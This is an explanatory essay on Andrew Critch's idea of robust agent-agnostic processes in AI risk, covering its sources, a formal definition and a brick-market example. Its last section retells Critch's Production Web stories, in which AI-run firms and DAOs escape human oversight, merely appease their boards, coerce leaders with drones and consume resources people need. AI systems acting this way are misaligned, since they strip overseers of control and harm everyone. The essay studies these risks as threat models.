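# Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes in AI Risk Analysis

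## Where the idea came from and the terms it uses

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process that tends to reach the same outcome despite disturbances and regardless of which agents carry out its steps. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes decisions and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a government, or an AI system that plans and carries out tasks. Andrew Critch, a mathematician by training who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He used it to explain how competition or deterrence among many actors could end in human extinction without any one person, company or AI system being the cause.

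The concept concerns whether an analyst should study the actors or the process that runs through them when many actors together produce a disaster. Social scientists call this choosing a unit of analysis, meaning the kind of thing that an explanation is about. Suppose a bridge jams every weekday at a quarter past eight. Studying one commuter could explain why she was late on Tuesday, perhaps because she overslept, but it wouldn't explain the daily jam, which would still form if every driver were replaced by another with the same office hours. The jam is explained by the office hours, the width of the bridge and the lack of a train, and the remedy lies in changing those conditions.

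Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" similarly in an online comment. He wrote that the term applies where roles, such as producer or consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents who fill them. To understand a market failure, Gilbert would first look at whether monopolies exist, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated firms are likely to capture their regulators, and whether workers have unions. He would then consider what a particular firm may or may not do.

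Critch thinks the actors and the process can both be described correctly, just as biology and chemistry both correctly describe the human body. Someone who studies the actors will try to make sure that each of them strongly prefers human survival, while someone who studies the process will try to reduce competitive pressure, the loss of customers, resources or power that actors suffer when they lag behind rivals. Critch considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary, but he complains that technical researchers have mostly worked on the first.

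### Alignment, poles and take-off

Much of that technical work is called alignment. In its narrow sense, alignment means getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. Researchers call this intent alignment if the system tries to do it and impact alignment if the system succeeds. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, insisted on the narrow sense because other writers use the same word for the far larger aim of making AI technology as a whole serve human values.

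In the broad sense of "aligned", an AI-driven extinction is an alignment failure by definition, since people do not want to go extinct. In the narrow sense, it is at least conceivable that every AI system serves its own user well while the systems together ruin everyone. Whether that could really happen is the main dispute about RAAPs, and the two sides quickly get confused when they use "aligned" in different senses.

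In single-single alignment, the simplest case, one AI system reliably does what its one principal wants. The principal is whoever the system acts for, which can be a person, a company's board or a government. An institution counts as a single principal only if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) leaves open when a real institution meets this condition.

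In a unipolar scenario, a single AI-enabled actor dominates, such as one government or one AI system that nobody else can check, while in a multipolar scenario several powerful AI-enabled actors trade, compete or fight with each other. Take-off is the period when AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts, which affects how much chance people have to notice and respond. In Critch's slow stories, AI takes over management and engineering jobs across industry over a period of years. In his fastest economic story, factories are spreading across the Earth little more than a year after a new piece of bargaining software appears.

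These two distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations. Critch wrote only about the two multipolar ones. He also asked readers not to dwell on speed, because he thinks a RAAP can arise whether its agents move quickly or slowly.

### Earlier work on failures with many actors

Before Critch, Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, described five ways in which AI systems that work acceptably alone can fail together. The first, which he calls accidental steering, is the closest to Critch's later concern. Several agents each pursue a goal by increasing a measure that tracks it up to a threshold *a*. Past *a*, increasing the measure further harms the goal. Each agent *i* can increase the measure by an amount α*ᵢ* that is smaller than *a*, but these amounts add up to more than *a*. For example, if the threshold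 is 10 and four agents can each add 3, no agent can reach the threshold alone, but together they reach 12.

No agent in this model needs to be malicious or to have a design flaw that testing it alone would reveal. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure also makes no assumption about what type of agent takes part, which anticipates the "agent-agnostic" half of Critch's term. But he still defines failure in terms of the individual agent, as something an agent does that worsens its own results because of what other agents do. He accepted as valid the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, that a single dominant AI is the more important source of existential risk. He argued for studying multi-agent failures because they were already occurring, largely unnoticed.

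The next step came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that AI catastrophe would probably not match the popular picture, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and rapidly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He offered two alternatives. In one, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, which leads to a slow-rolling catastrophe. In the other, training, like competitive economies and ecosystems, produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Two years later, Critch echoed Christiano's title and also described a slow decline without a villain. Christiano's account still begins with what the trained systems pursue, whereas Critch wanted to direct attention to the pressures under which people build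 and deploy them.

ARCHES, which Critch wrote with David Krueger of the Montreal AI institute Mila, appeared in mid-2020. It is a long survey of twenty-nine research directions for AI researchers who already have some interest in preventing human extinction. Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, which they classify as single/single, single/multi, multi/single or multi/multi. The first term refers to the number of human stakeholders and the second to the number of AI systems, so in multi/multi delegation many stakeholders delegate to many systems.

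Most research on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay there for long, and they gave four reasons:

- Outsiders will want to own or share control of any powerful system.
- The system's creators may fall out over how to use it, particularly once they see what it can do.
- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Rival research groups will see what the system can do and try to reproduce it.

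The first two reasons lead to more stakeholders, and the last two lead to more systems. The resulting claim, which Critch and Krueger call the multiplicity thesis, is that soon after one person can effectively delegate to one powerful AI system, there will be incentives for more people to share control of it or for others to replicate it.

This does not mean the result will be a disaster. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as grounds for optimism. Governments signed it only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, and institutions might manage many powerful AI systems equally well without special technical help. As grounds for pessimism, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing investors interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of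 financial markets. They do not predict which precedent will hold. They conclude with a value judgement that it is wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world urgently needs the answers. This claim is weaker than the one Critch made the following year, and easier to accept.

Two passages in ARCHES come very close to the RAAP idea. In the first, which Critch and Krueger call uncoordinated development, group A runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability, group B publishes an algorithm that happens to supply it, and the combination becomes unstoppable although neither group built it. In the second, which concerns economic displacement, autonomous corporations gradually outcompete human ones, first perhaps in finance or manufacturing and later in mining and forestry, until the machine economy can sustain itself without people. Humans then have nothing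 to trade that the corporations need, and no one in particular is responsible for having deployed that economy. ARCHES also uses the term "agent-agnostic", describing its definition of "AI system" as "intentionally general and agent-agnostic". It does not make the further claim that the same outcome might occur whichever groups or corporations were involved.

Critch explained the motive more bluntly in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Engineers usually use "safety" to mean preventing an acute event at one time and place, such as a car crash. A society can also destroy itself over years as many agents get in each other's way. The tools for preventing that look more like ethics, which he described as principles for getting many agents to work together. According to the interview's introduction, he considered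 the most likely source of extinction risk to be externalities, meaning harms to people outside a transaction, from competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders.

### From the research survey to the post of March 2021

On 19 November 2020 Critch turned this worry into career advice. He scored ten existing fields of AI research on how much new contributions would help prevent extinction, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches a system what its user wants, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, the study of how algorithms can combine the wishes of many people, got 7, and research on accountability in machine learning got 8. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, also got 8, even though he classed it as single/single. But he said about half his reason for writing was concern that progress on single/single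 alignment would not be enough.

In the post, Critch supposes that the world performs some AI-related operation a million times, and that any single instance could precipitate a catastrophe. He calculates that to be even 55% sure all million are safe, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each on average, because 0.9999994 to the millionth power is roughly 0.55. This calculation supports making each operation safer, but it does not cover operations that are harmless individually and harmful together.

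Christiano questioned Critch about that gap in the discussion under Critch's post. He said there are obvious ways to proceed once single/single alignment works. Firms and governments can use aligned AI as they now use staff, and AI systems that represent individuals can deal with each other in markets or democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, and asked which of the risks in such a world technical research could address. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not make society as a whole healthier, and might only hasten a destructive outcome. He argued that a system also has to fit into society by being transparent and by being visibly fair and beneficial to people other than its user. He attributed the largest share of his probability of extinction to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users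 or creators, and referred Christiano to his next post for illustrations.

Critch published that next post, on RAAPs, on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI risk researchers discuss their work. He presented it as the sequel to the November survey, which had stressed situations with many stakeholders but contained no concrete story of how humanity might die out. The new post gave several, about automated companies and automated retaliation in war.

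Critch credited Gilbert with comments, interdisciplinary feedback and input on the concept. The post draws on sociology as well as computer science. Critch had recently come across the sociologists' notion of a field, a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains people's behavior better than free choice or chance does. He connected this with mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. In his account, the rules shape the field, and the field gives rise to RAAPs. He also listed forerunners, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2016 about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans, and Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whose concept of "structural risk" was already fairly agent-agnostic.

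Gilbert and Critch had slightly different ideas in mind. Gilbert thought disaster was most likely to come through particular kinds of market failure, and concluded that governments might need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Critch also included wars, and thought some RAAPs could protect people. He endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a competitive market in regulatory services, which he saw as an attempt to set up a protective RAAP.

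Critch addressed the post to researchers and institutions concerned with existential risk from AI, and to AI researchers especially. He saw little overlap between the technically minded people who thought about how AI could cause extinction and a large, growing group who studied group-level phenomena such as alliances and the overuse of shared resources. The second group often used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a common environment. Critch wanted the first group to learn from the second, focus more on RAAPs, and work out how to make them safe for humanity. He offered no worked-out solution and said that people should recognize a problem even before anyone has a convincing answer to it.

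The advice is slightly at odds with the November scores, in which Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for its help in preventing extinction. He feared that its main use would be to let companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. But he also gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value, and the later recommendation was likewise about what people worried about extinction could learn from it.

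## What makes a process robust and agent-agnostic

### The group walking to a restaurant

Critch's first example of a RAAP, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because people may trade places many times on the way without changing where they all eat. Whoever is at the front takes more responsibility for choosing the path, and whoever is at the back mostly follows, so "leader" and "follower" are roles that different people can fill.

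Robustness concerns whether a process withstands disturbances, such as a distraction, a closed road or a dead phone battery, while agent-agnosticism concerns who carries out its steps. A process can have either property without the other.

A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic. Suppose a guide is leading twelve tourists to a restaurant that only she knows how to find. The tour is robust because the group will almost certainly arrive even if roadworks block a street and she has to take another, or a tourist stops to photograph a church and she has to wait. It is not at all agent-agnostic, because the group would almost certainly not arrive if she traded places with one of the tourists.

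A process can be agent-agnostic without being robust. A group following a printed list of turns through a city that none of them knows will arrive whichever member reads the list aloud. But if roadworks block a street on the list, they will be lost, whoever is reading. A row of dominoes is similar, since anyone can push the first one over but a single missing domino stops the fall.

How a group with no plan chooses where to eat is neither robust nor agent-agnostic. The choice depends on who is walking in front, and a rain shower could send everyone into the nearest bar instead.

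The changes in Critch's example are fairly mild. The distraction is temporary and affects one walker. If it lasted all evening and affected everybody, nobody would reach the restaurant. The people who trade places have all agreed to eat there, and Critch doesn't consider what would happen if half of them had already had dinner. He describes the consensus in such cases as fragile and thinks it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

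He was also unsure about the word "robust" and wondered whether "resilient" would be better. In everyday speech, a robust thing resists disturbance, while a resilient thing recovers from it. The straggler leaves the group and returns, which sounds more like resilience. Critch attributes such recoveries to control loops, which are feedbacks that correct deviations. The definition covers both resistance and recovery because it concerns only where the process ends up.

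### The definition in symbols

Critch defined the concept in words. Symbols make it easier to see which details a speaker has to supply.

Let *S* be the rules of the situation, meaning who can do what and what follows when they do it. Let *A* be the set of agents who might fill the roles. An assignment *a* puts an agent from *A* into each role. Let *D* be the set of disturbances that might occur, and count "nothing goes wrong" as one of them. Together, the rules, the assignment and the disturbance *d* produce a result, *S*(*a*, *d*). Finally, let *O* be the set of results that count as the outcome. The process is a RAAP with respect to *O*, *A* and *D* if

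*S*(*a*, *d*) ∈ *O* for every *d* in *D*,

and this holds for all but a small fraction ε of the possible assignments *a*.

Robustness alone means that the result stays in *O* as *d* varies, with the actual assignment fixed. Agent-agnosticism alone means that it stays in *O* as *a* varies, provided nothing goes wrong. If chance is involved, the result need only fall in *O* with high probability. This fits Critch's wording, since he writes of a "robust tendency" and describes the steps as only "somewhat agnostic" about who carries them out.

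The claim that something is a RAAP is meaningful only if *O*, *A* and *D* are specified, because any process meets the condition for some choice of the three sets. A coin toss qualifies if *O* is "heads or tails", and the guided tour qualifies if *A* contains only people whom the guide has taught the way. But almost nothing qualifies if *D* includes an asteroid that destroys the Earth.

The traffic jam on the bridge is a RAAP if *O* is "a jam before nine o'clock", *A* is the set of people with the same office hours, and *D* contains ordinary rain and breakdowns. It stops being one if *A* consists mostly of retired people, who can cross at noon, or if *D* includes public holidays. Someone who says the jam happens "whoever is driving" probably means the narrower sets, but a listener may assume the wider ones.

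How specifically the speaker describes *O* also matters. "They all eat at the restaurant" is true for nearly every order of walkers, but adding "with Maria arriving first" makes it true for far fewer. A vague outcome is easy to guarantee but gives little information, so the most informative claims combine a narrow *O* with a wide *A* and a wide *D*.

A process that passes the test for nearly every assignment in a large set may still fail for a smaller group within that set, because the few exceptions may all lie there. This matters for predictions about future AI systems, which may resemble the exceptions more than they resemble the average.

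### Five firms, one of them willing to automate

In a simple example, five firms make identical bricks. A brick costs 10 cents to make by hand and 6 cents to make by machine, and every firm starts out working by hand and charging 11 cents. Customers see all the prices and buy from the cheapest firm, and a firm that loses its customers closes. The owner of Firm 3 is willing to buy machines, but the other four owners would rather close.

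Firm 3 buys the machines and cuts its price to 9 cents. The others cannot match that without losing a cent on every brick, so they lose their customers and close. Let the outcome *O* be that machines make every brick on the market.

If the owner of Firm 1 is the willing one instead, and the owner of Firm 3 is one of the four who refuse, Firm 1 buys the machines, the other firms close, and machines again make every brick. The same happens with Firm 2, 4 or 5. *O* follows whichever of the five owners is willing, so an observer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter who the agents are.

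Now suppose the one willing owner sells her firm to someone who feels the same way as the other four. Nobody buys machines, the price stays at 11 cents, and *O* never happens, even though the rules have not changed.

"Whichever agents carry out the steps" therefore covers two claims, that a process survives reassignment and that it survives replacement. In reassignment, the same agents swap roles or act in a different order. In replacement, agents of a different kind, with other aims or abilities, take over the roles. The brick market withstands every reassignment but fails after a single replacement. Critch's walking group also illustrates only reassignment, and evidence about reassignment doesn't show what would happen after a replacement.

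If each of *n* owners is independently willing with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five owners who can each be willing or unwilling form 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and *O* follows in the 31 that contain at least one willing owner. That is about 97%, which sounds like "nearly every". It doesn't show that replacement rarely matters, because counting the combinations equally assumes that an owner is as likely to be willing as not.

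| Chance that any one owner is willing | Chance of *O* with 5 firms | Chance of *O* with 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |

A process's robustness depends largely on how many agents are involved. If one willing firm is enough to bring about *O*, then with a hundred firms *O* will almost certainly happen even if willingness is quite rare. With five firms, whether *O* happens depends heavily on the owners' characters.

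The formula also assumes that the owners decide independently. If all hundred follow the same trade association, which has a 5% chance of favouring machines, the chance of *O* falls from 99% to 5%. The same might happen if a hundred companies delegated the decision to copies of one AI model, since their choices would be strongly correlated.

Whether *O* survives a disturbance also depends on the number of willing firms. With one willing firm, a fire there delays *O* by a year if the owner rebuilds and prevents it if she goes bankrupt. With two, *O* would still happen if one went bankrupt, and in general *O* can survive the loss of *k* − 1 of *k* willing firms. So a market can be completely agnostic about which firm automates and still need some firm to do it.

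Critch claims that some processes would continue even if people fixed or shut down one particular AI system or firm. This can be true even where changing all the agents would prevent the outcome. For example, in a brick market with two owners willing to buy machines, persuading one of them not to buy would not stop the process, as Critch expects, but persuading both would.

Whether this market is agent-agnostic also depends on the choice of outcome. It is agent-agnostic about how people make bricks, but who gets rich from them depends heavily on particular agents. If *O* is "Firm 3 survives", which is presumably what the owner of Firm 3 cares about, the result depends almost entirely on who is willing to automate.

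### Explaining by roles, and treating a process as an agent

Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, intended his preference for explaining by roles to cover decisions "responsible for path-dependent behaviors". Path dependence, in which early events shape what can happen later, differs somewhat from Critch's idea that different paths lead to one outcome. For example, a keyboard layout that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, because typists learn it and manufacturers then build it. The structure of the market explains why one layout wins, but an early accident may decide which one. Such a market is agent-agnostic if *O* is "one layout dominates", but not if *O* is "this layout dominates".

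Gilbert's version is also comparative. An analyst can apply it by asking which facts would most help a stranger predict the result. In the brick market, a stranger could predict *O* if she knew that customers buy the cheapest bricks and that one of the five owners is willing to automate. She would learn little from a character sketch of Firm 3's owner if she didn't know how customers behaved. If she knew only that there were producers and customers, she would still need to know that at least one producer was willing to automate. Roles therefore explain a lot in this example, but not everything.

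If roles matter so much, it is tempting to treat the process itself as a kind of agent. For readers who want to do that, Critch offers an informal account with two conditions. It begins with "host agents", which are the people, firms or AI systems that the process runs on, and with "Cartesian boundaries". An agent's Cartesian boundary is the line between it and its surroundings, across which it receives information and acts. (The name comes from René Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world.) A RAAP counts as an agent if

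- its boundary cuts across the boundaries of its host agents, and
- it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of those hosts.

As an agent, the walking group would consist of each walker's legs and some of their attention for half an hour. It would exclude the rest of their lives, such as their jobs, so its boundary would run through each walker. The second condition is fairly weak because it involves interference with only one host. The brick market satisfies it when two owners are willing to automate, but not when only one is.

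Critch advises against using this account to read his post because he thinks treating RAAPs as agents "would introduce more confusion than it's worth", though he allows that it might produce interesting research ideas. He later repeats that people shouldn't anthropomorphize RAAPs.

Critch doesn't spell out the confusion, but one likely source is that people expect an agent to foresee obstacles and plan around them. Brick buyers who each choose the cheapest brick will not notice that parliament is debating a law on automation, or organise against it, but Firm 3 might. Anyone who predicts that "the market" will resist regulation therefore has to identify the firms that will resist, or some feedback that would undo the regulation without anybody planning it. However, predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the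 intentional stance, sometimes works very well for things that nobody thinks have minds, such as thermostats. So Critch's advice is best taken as a warning about careless predictions, since the two conditions are not contradictory.

### Mechanisms and fields

Critch summarized the link from rules to RAAPs as "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs", where a mechanism is a set of rules for interaction. He pointed to two sociological works on fields, John Levi Martin's *What Is Field Theory?* (2003) and Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam's *A Theory of Fields* (2012).

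Martin described field theory as a way to explain regularities in people's behavior by their positions relative to one another. A position exerts a force that people feel as a motive rather than as outside compulsion. The brick market fits this description. Nobody orders the four reluctant owners to buy machines or close, but each faces a price of 9 cents and a cost of 10, and feels a pressure that anyone else in the same position would also feel.

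In this example, the mechanism is the visible prices, the customers' freedom to switch, and the bankruptcy rules. The field is the resulting arrangement of positions, in which every firm with costs above the lowest price is in trouble. The RAAP is the sequence in which one firm buys machines and the others close.

Someone could also use the links in Critch's chain to find places to intervene. Suppose the government sets a minimum price of 11 cents. Firm 3 still buys its machines and makes 5 cents on each brick, but it can't undercut the other firms. If customers spread their orders when prices are equal, the other four stay open and keep making 1 cent a brick. *O* no longer happens, even though the five owners and their opinions are the same.

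A definition of a RAAP needs to state which agents it covers, as economists who work on mechanism design already do for their rules. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what the object is worth to her can't do better than to bid that amount. If three people value a painting at £50, £70 and £90, the third wins and pays £70. If they swap valuations, the painting still goes to whoever now values it at £90. But if someone who misunderstands the rules takes that bidder's place and bids £45, half of what the painting is worth to him, he loses to the person who values it at £70. The guarantee holds however valuations are reassigned among bidders who understand the rules, but it does not extend to other kinds of bidders.

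Field theory has a weakness similar to the emptiness of an unspecified RAAP. Critics call it circular, as Martin acknowledged, though he thought this might be more of an advantage than a defect. If the only evidence of a field's force is that people behave as though they felt it, then any behaviour can confirm that a field exists. The brick market example avoids this circularity because the prices and costs are visible before anyone acts on them.

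Fligstein and McAdam's version fits Critch's purpose less neatly than his one-line summary might suggest. They divide the members of a field into incumbents, whom the existing arrangement favours, and challengers, who have less influence and wait for an opening. Different organisations could fill these roles. But Fligstein and McAdam also emphasise social skill, the ability to get other people to cooperate by creating shared meanings and identities, which they think matters most when a field is new or in crisis. If they are right, agent-agnosticism can vary over the life of a single field. An industry's outcome may depend heavily on who is there in its chaotic first years, but be the same under almost any management once the industry has settled. This makes the concept harder to apply to AI, where much of the industry is new.

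### Older accounts of explanation

Philosophers have also long argued about whether to explain social events in terms of individuals or structures. Individualists explain them in terms of individuals and their interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes two holist theses. The first is that social science cannot do without explanations that refer to social wholes. The second is that such explanations don't always need an account of the individuals involved.

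Critch is close to the first thesis, since he considers interventions on structure "arguably necessary", but his argument doesn't require the second. The case of the five firms is a reason to be wary of the second thesis, because an explanation that mentions only the rules of the brick market leaves out the fact that somebody was willing to automate.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's account of explanation, notably in *Program Explanation* (1990), helps show what the structural part of an explanation contributes. In one of their examples, a sealed flask of water cracks when the water boils. Particular molecules break the glass by striking it at a weak point. "The water was boiling" is still a good explanation, even though the boiling is not a further thing that strikes the glass, because it ensured that some molecules or other would strike hard enough. If the molecules that broke the glass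 had been elsewhere, others would have broken it. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the crack, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen while the underlying machinery produces them.

The temperature of the water in a flask fixes the spread of speeds among an astronomical number of molecules, so some will always be fast. Low prices and watchful customers might programme for automation in the same way, by ensuring that some firm will automate, but nothing comparable guarantees that one of five owners will be willing to buy machines. The analogy is good only when the population of agents is large and varied.

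In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernandez (2010) accept that program explanation works for higher-level properties but deny that it works for higher-order ones. They argue that the framework does not distinguish the two, and so covers a narrower range of explanations than its defenders suppose. In a common usage, a higher-level property belongs to a whole made of parts, as boiling belongs to the water and not to any one molecule. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that does a certain job. For instance, a pill is a sedative if it has some chemical make-up that puts people to sleep.

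Bliss and Fernandez's objection affects some statements about RAAPs more than others. "The market is competitive" attributes what looks like a higher-level property to a whole market. "This firm is a producer" is arguably closer to the sedative example, since a firm is a producer if it has whatever staff, machines or software do the producing. If the objection is right, Jackson and Pettit's account supports explanations that cite the state of the whole market, but it can't simply be extended to explanations that cite roles, the kind Gilbert emphasised.

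Jackson and Pettit's account concerns which parts produce a result, while Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983) concerns which history leads to it. An ordinary causal explanation describes the events that actually produced a result, whereas an equilibrium explanation shows why any of a wide range of histories would have produced it.

Sober's example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 50 males and 100 females, and they produce 200 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average four offspring each and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is hereditary, sons will become more common. If males outnumber females, the advantage reverses. The population therefore moves towards equal numbers whichever sex is more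 common at the start (strictly, towards equal parental investment in each sex), so a biologist can explain the ratio without knowing what it was a thousand generations ago.

Here *D* is the range of starting ratios, which has limits, since a population with no males will die out. Fisher's argument also needs some parents to have a hereditary tendency to have more sons or more daughters. If every parent had the same tendency, selection couldn't change the ratio. These parents play the same part as the willing owner in the brick market, because the argument needs some of them to exist but the ratio doesn't depend on which parents they are.

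List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, offered a formal way to decide when an explanation at the level of individuals is enough. Their test relies on the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Let *C* be a property of a group, such as a competitive market, and let *E* be the effect. *C* causes *E* if two things are true:

1. If *C* were present, *E* would occur.
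2. If *C* were absent, *E* would not occur.

Many different patterns of individual attitudes and behaviour can realise the same *C*. The causal relation between *C* and *E* is "microrealization-robust" if it would still hold when individuals realised *C* in another way. List and Spiekermann argue that in that case the group-level explanation is the right one. The pattern that actually occurred fails the second part of the test, because *E* would have occurred without it.

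In the brick example, let *C* be "customers buy the cheapest bricks and at least one owner is willing to automate", and let *E* be the outcome *O*, that machines make every brick. *O* follows if *C* holds but not otherwise, because without *C* either nobody buys machines or undercutting wins no customers. *O* follows whichever of the 31 combinations of willing owners realises *C*, so the relation is microrealization-robust.

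Suppose two owners are willing, including the owner of Firm 3. If she had been unwilling, the other would have automated, so her decision fails the second part of the test and the group-level explanation is better. If she is the only willing owner, the answer depends on what would have happened if she had been unwilling. Suppose a machine salesman was going from door to door and would have kept going until somebody bought. Then another firm would have taken her place, and her decision made no difference to *O*. But if nobody else would have bought machines, her willingness passes both parts of the test, and "the owner of Firm 3 wanted machines" is a good explanation of what happened.

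The two cases look identical from outside, because the same firm buys the same machines and the same four firms close. An investigator could tell them apart only by learning what would have happened otherwise, for example by finding out whether the other owners had asked for quotations. List and Spiekermann's condition therefore still requires distinguishing reassignment from replacement, since the choice between explanations depends on which of the two would have occurred.

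Their test also requires something that the definition of a RAAP does not: to show that a structure explains an outcome, one has to find a realistic change to the structure that would prevent it. In the brick market, the minimum price of 11 cents is such a change, because it prevents the spread of machines from closing the other four firms. Under the definition alone, the market would also formally qualify as a RAAP if *O* were "all five owners are dead within two hundred years", since *O* follows for every assignment and every ordinary disturbance. But the market doesn't explain the deaths, because they would happen under any rules.

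## The Production Web and Flash War stories

Critch's Production Web stories begin with competition much like that in the previous section's brick market, where one firm buys machines and its rivals close. They follow this competition through the whole economy until no humans are left. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story four times, changing some details each time, and adds a shorter story about war in two versions. Critch attached no probabilities to any of them. He thought that if readers could easily picture the events, it was probably because the market forces in the background seemed realistic.

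### Management software comes first

Version 1a, which Critch labels "management first", begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and settle some conflicts without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that make little use of it fall behind, which puts pressure on others to adopt it.

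The most automated companies respond faster and can handle more deals at once, and a small trading economy forms among them. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls this network a production web, and it can keep running without input from outside companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

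Meanwhile, people lose the ability to oversee the web. Each company loosely maximises production in its own industry, but its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model) that was trained to yield productive business practices when the software was new. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they would audit. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts don't help either, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plentiful goods at very low prices.

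Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival. By then the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen in the air.

No company in this version sets out to kill anyone. Until late in the story, most of the people affected also seem to gain from each step, as customers or as well-paid retirees, so it is hard to say when they should have objected.

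### Engineers, banks and a faster clock

Version 1b changes the order of automation. The new algorithm writes computer code from engineers' instructions, so it replaces engineers first, sometimes including the chief technology officer. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and suppliers, and some use the coding assistant to write negotiation software. Software replaces managers later, when a company in the web develops a "manager-assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The rest of the story is the same as in 1a.

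Version 1c also starts with management software but changes what banks and governments do. Some banks retain the web's business by automating to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators, who still have records to request, demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules either relax them too or lose significance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government can do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

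This version matters because the overseers do roughly what a reader of 1a might have recommended. Their oversight still fails because the countries are also competing, so no government can keep strict rules without putting its country at a disadvantage.

Version 1d is much faster and replaces ordinary companies with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run largely on software. A DAO's rules and money are in smart contracts, programs on a digital currency's shared ledger that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. In real DAOs, people who own the organisation's tokens usually vote on what it does. Critch's fictional DAOs use AI to find and negotiate business deals.

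On Day 1 a company called CoinMart launches a currency called GasCoin. To encourage people to use it, CoinMart gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language, which developers use to build DAOs. Each DAO looks for profitable relationships between businesses, arranges them by email and takes a share of the profits in GasCoin. There are five DAOs by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. They acquire computing power to improve their bargaining methods, and by Day 90 many can model human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably.

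Some DAOs then set up anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By Day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market starts building free solar-powered houses. At first, about 100,000 carpenters build 10,000 houses a day, and robots raise the rate to 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. Many homeowners get free cars, yachts or new houses to keep them from calling for regulation as house prices fall. By the start of the second year, a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed country to give up its weapons, in some cases after lethal drones visited the country's leader.

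Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three conical sectors, and each fortifies its own. Over the following months, people realise they can't stop this, and the story ends as the others do. Critch doesn't date the end, but the sequence seems to take about two years.

Critch's figures for the factories can't hold for long. Each one takes around six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more a day until its resources run out. Even if every factory closed after one day, a single factory would have 5¹², or about 244 million, successors after twelve days. That is more than one for each of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land. For the process to last months, shortages of materials, energy or sites would have to slow it almost immediately, and Critch doesn't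 describe any.

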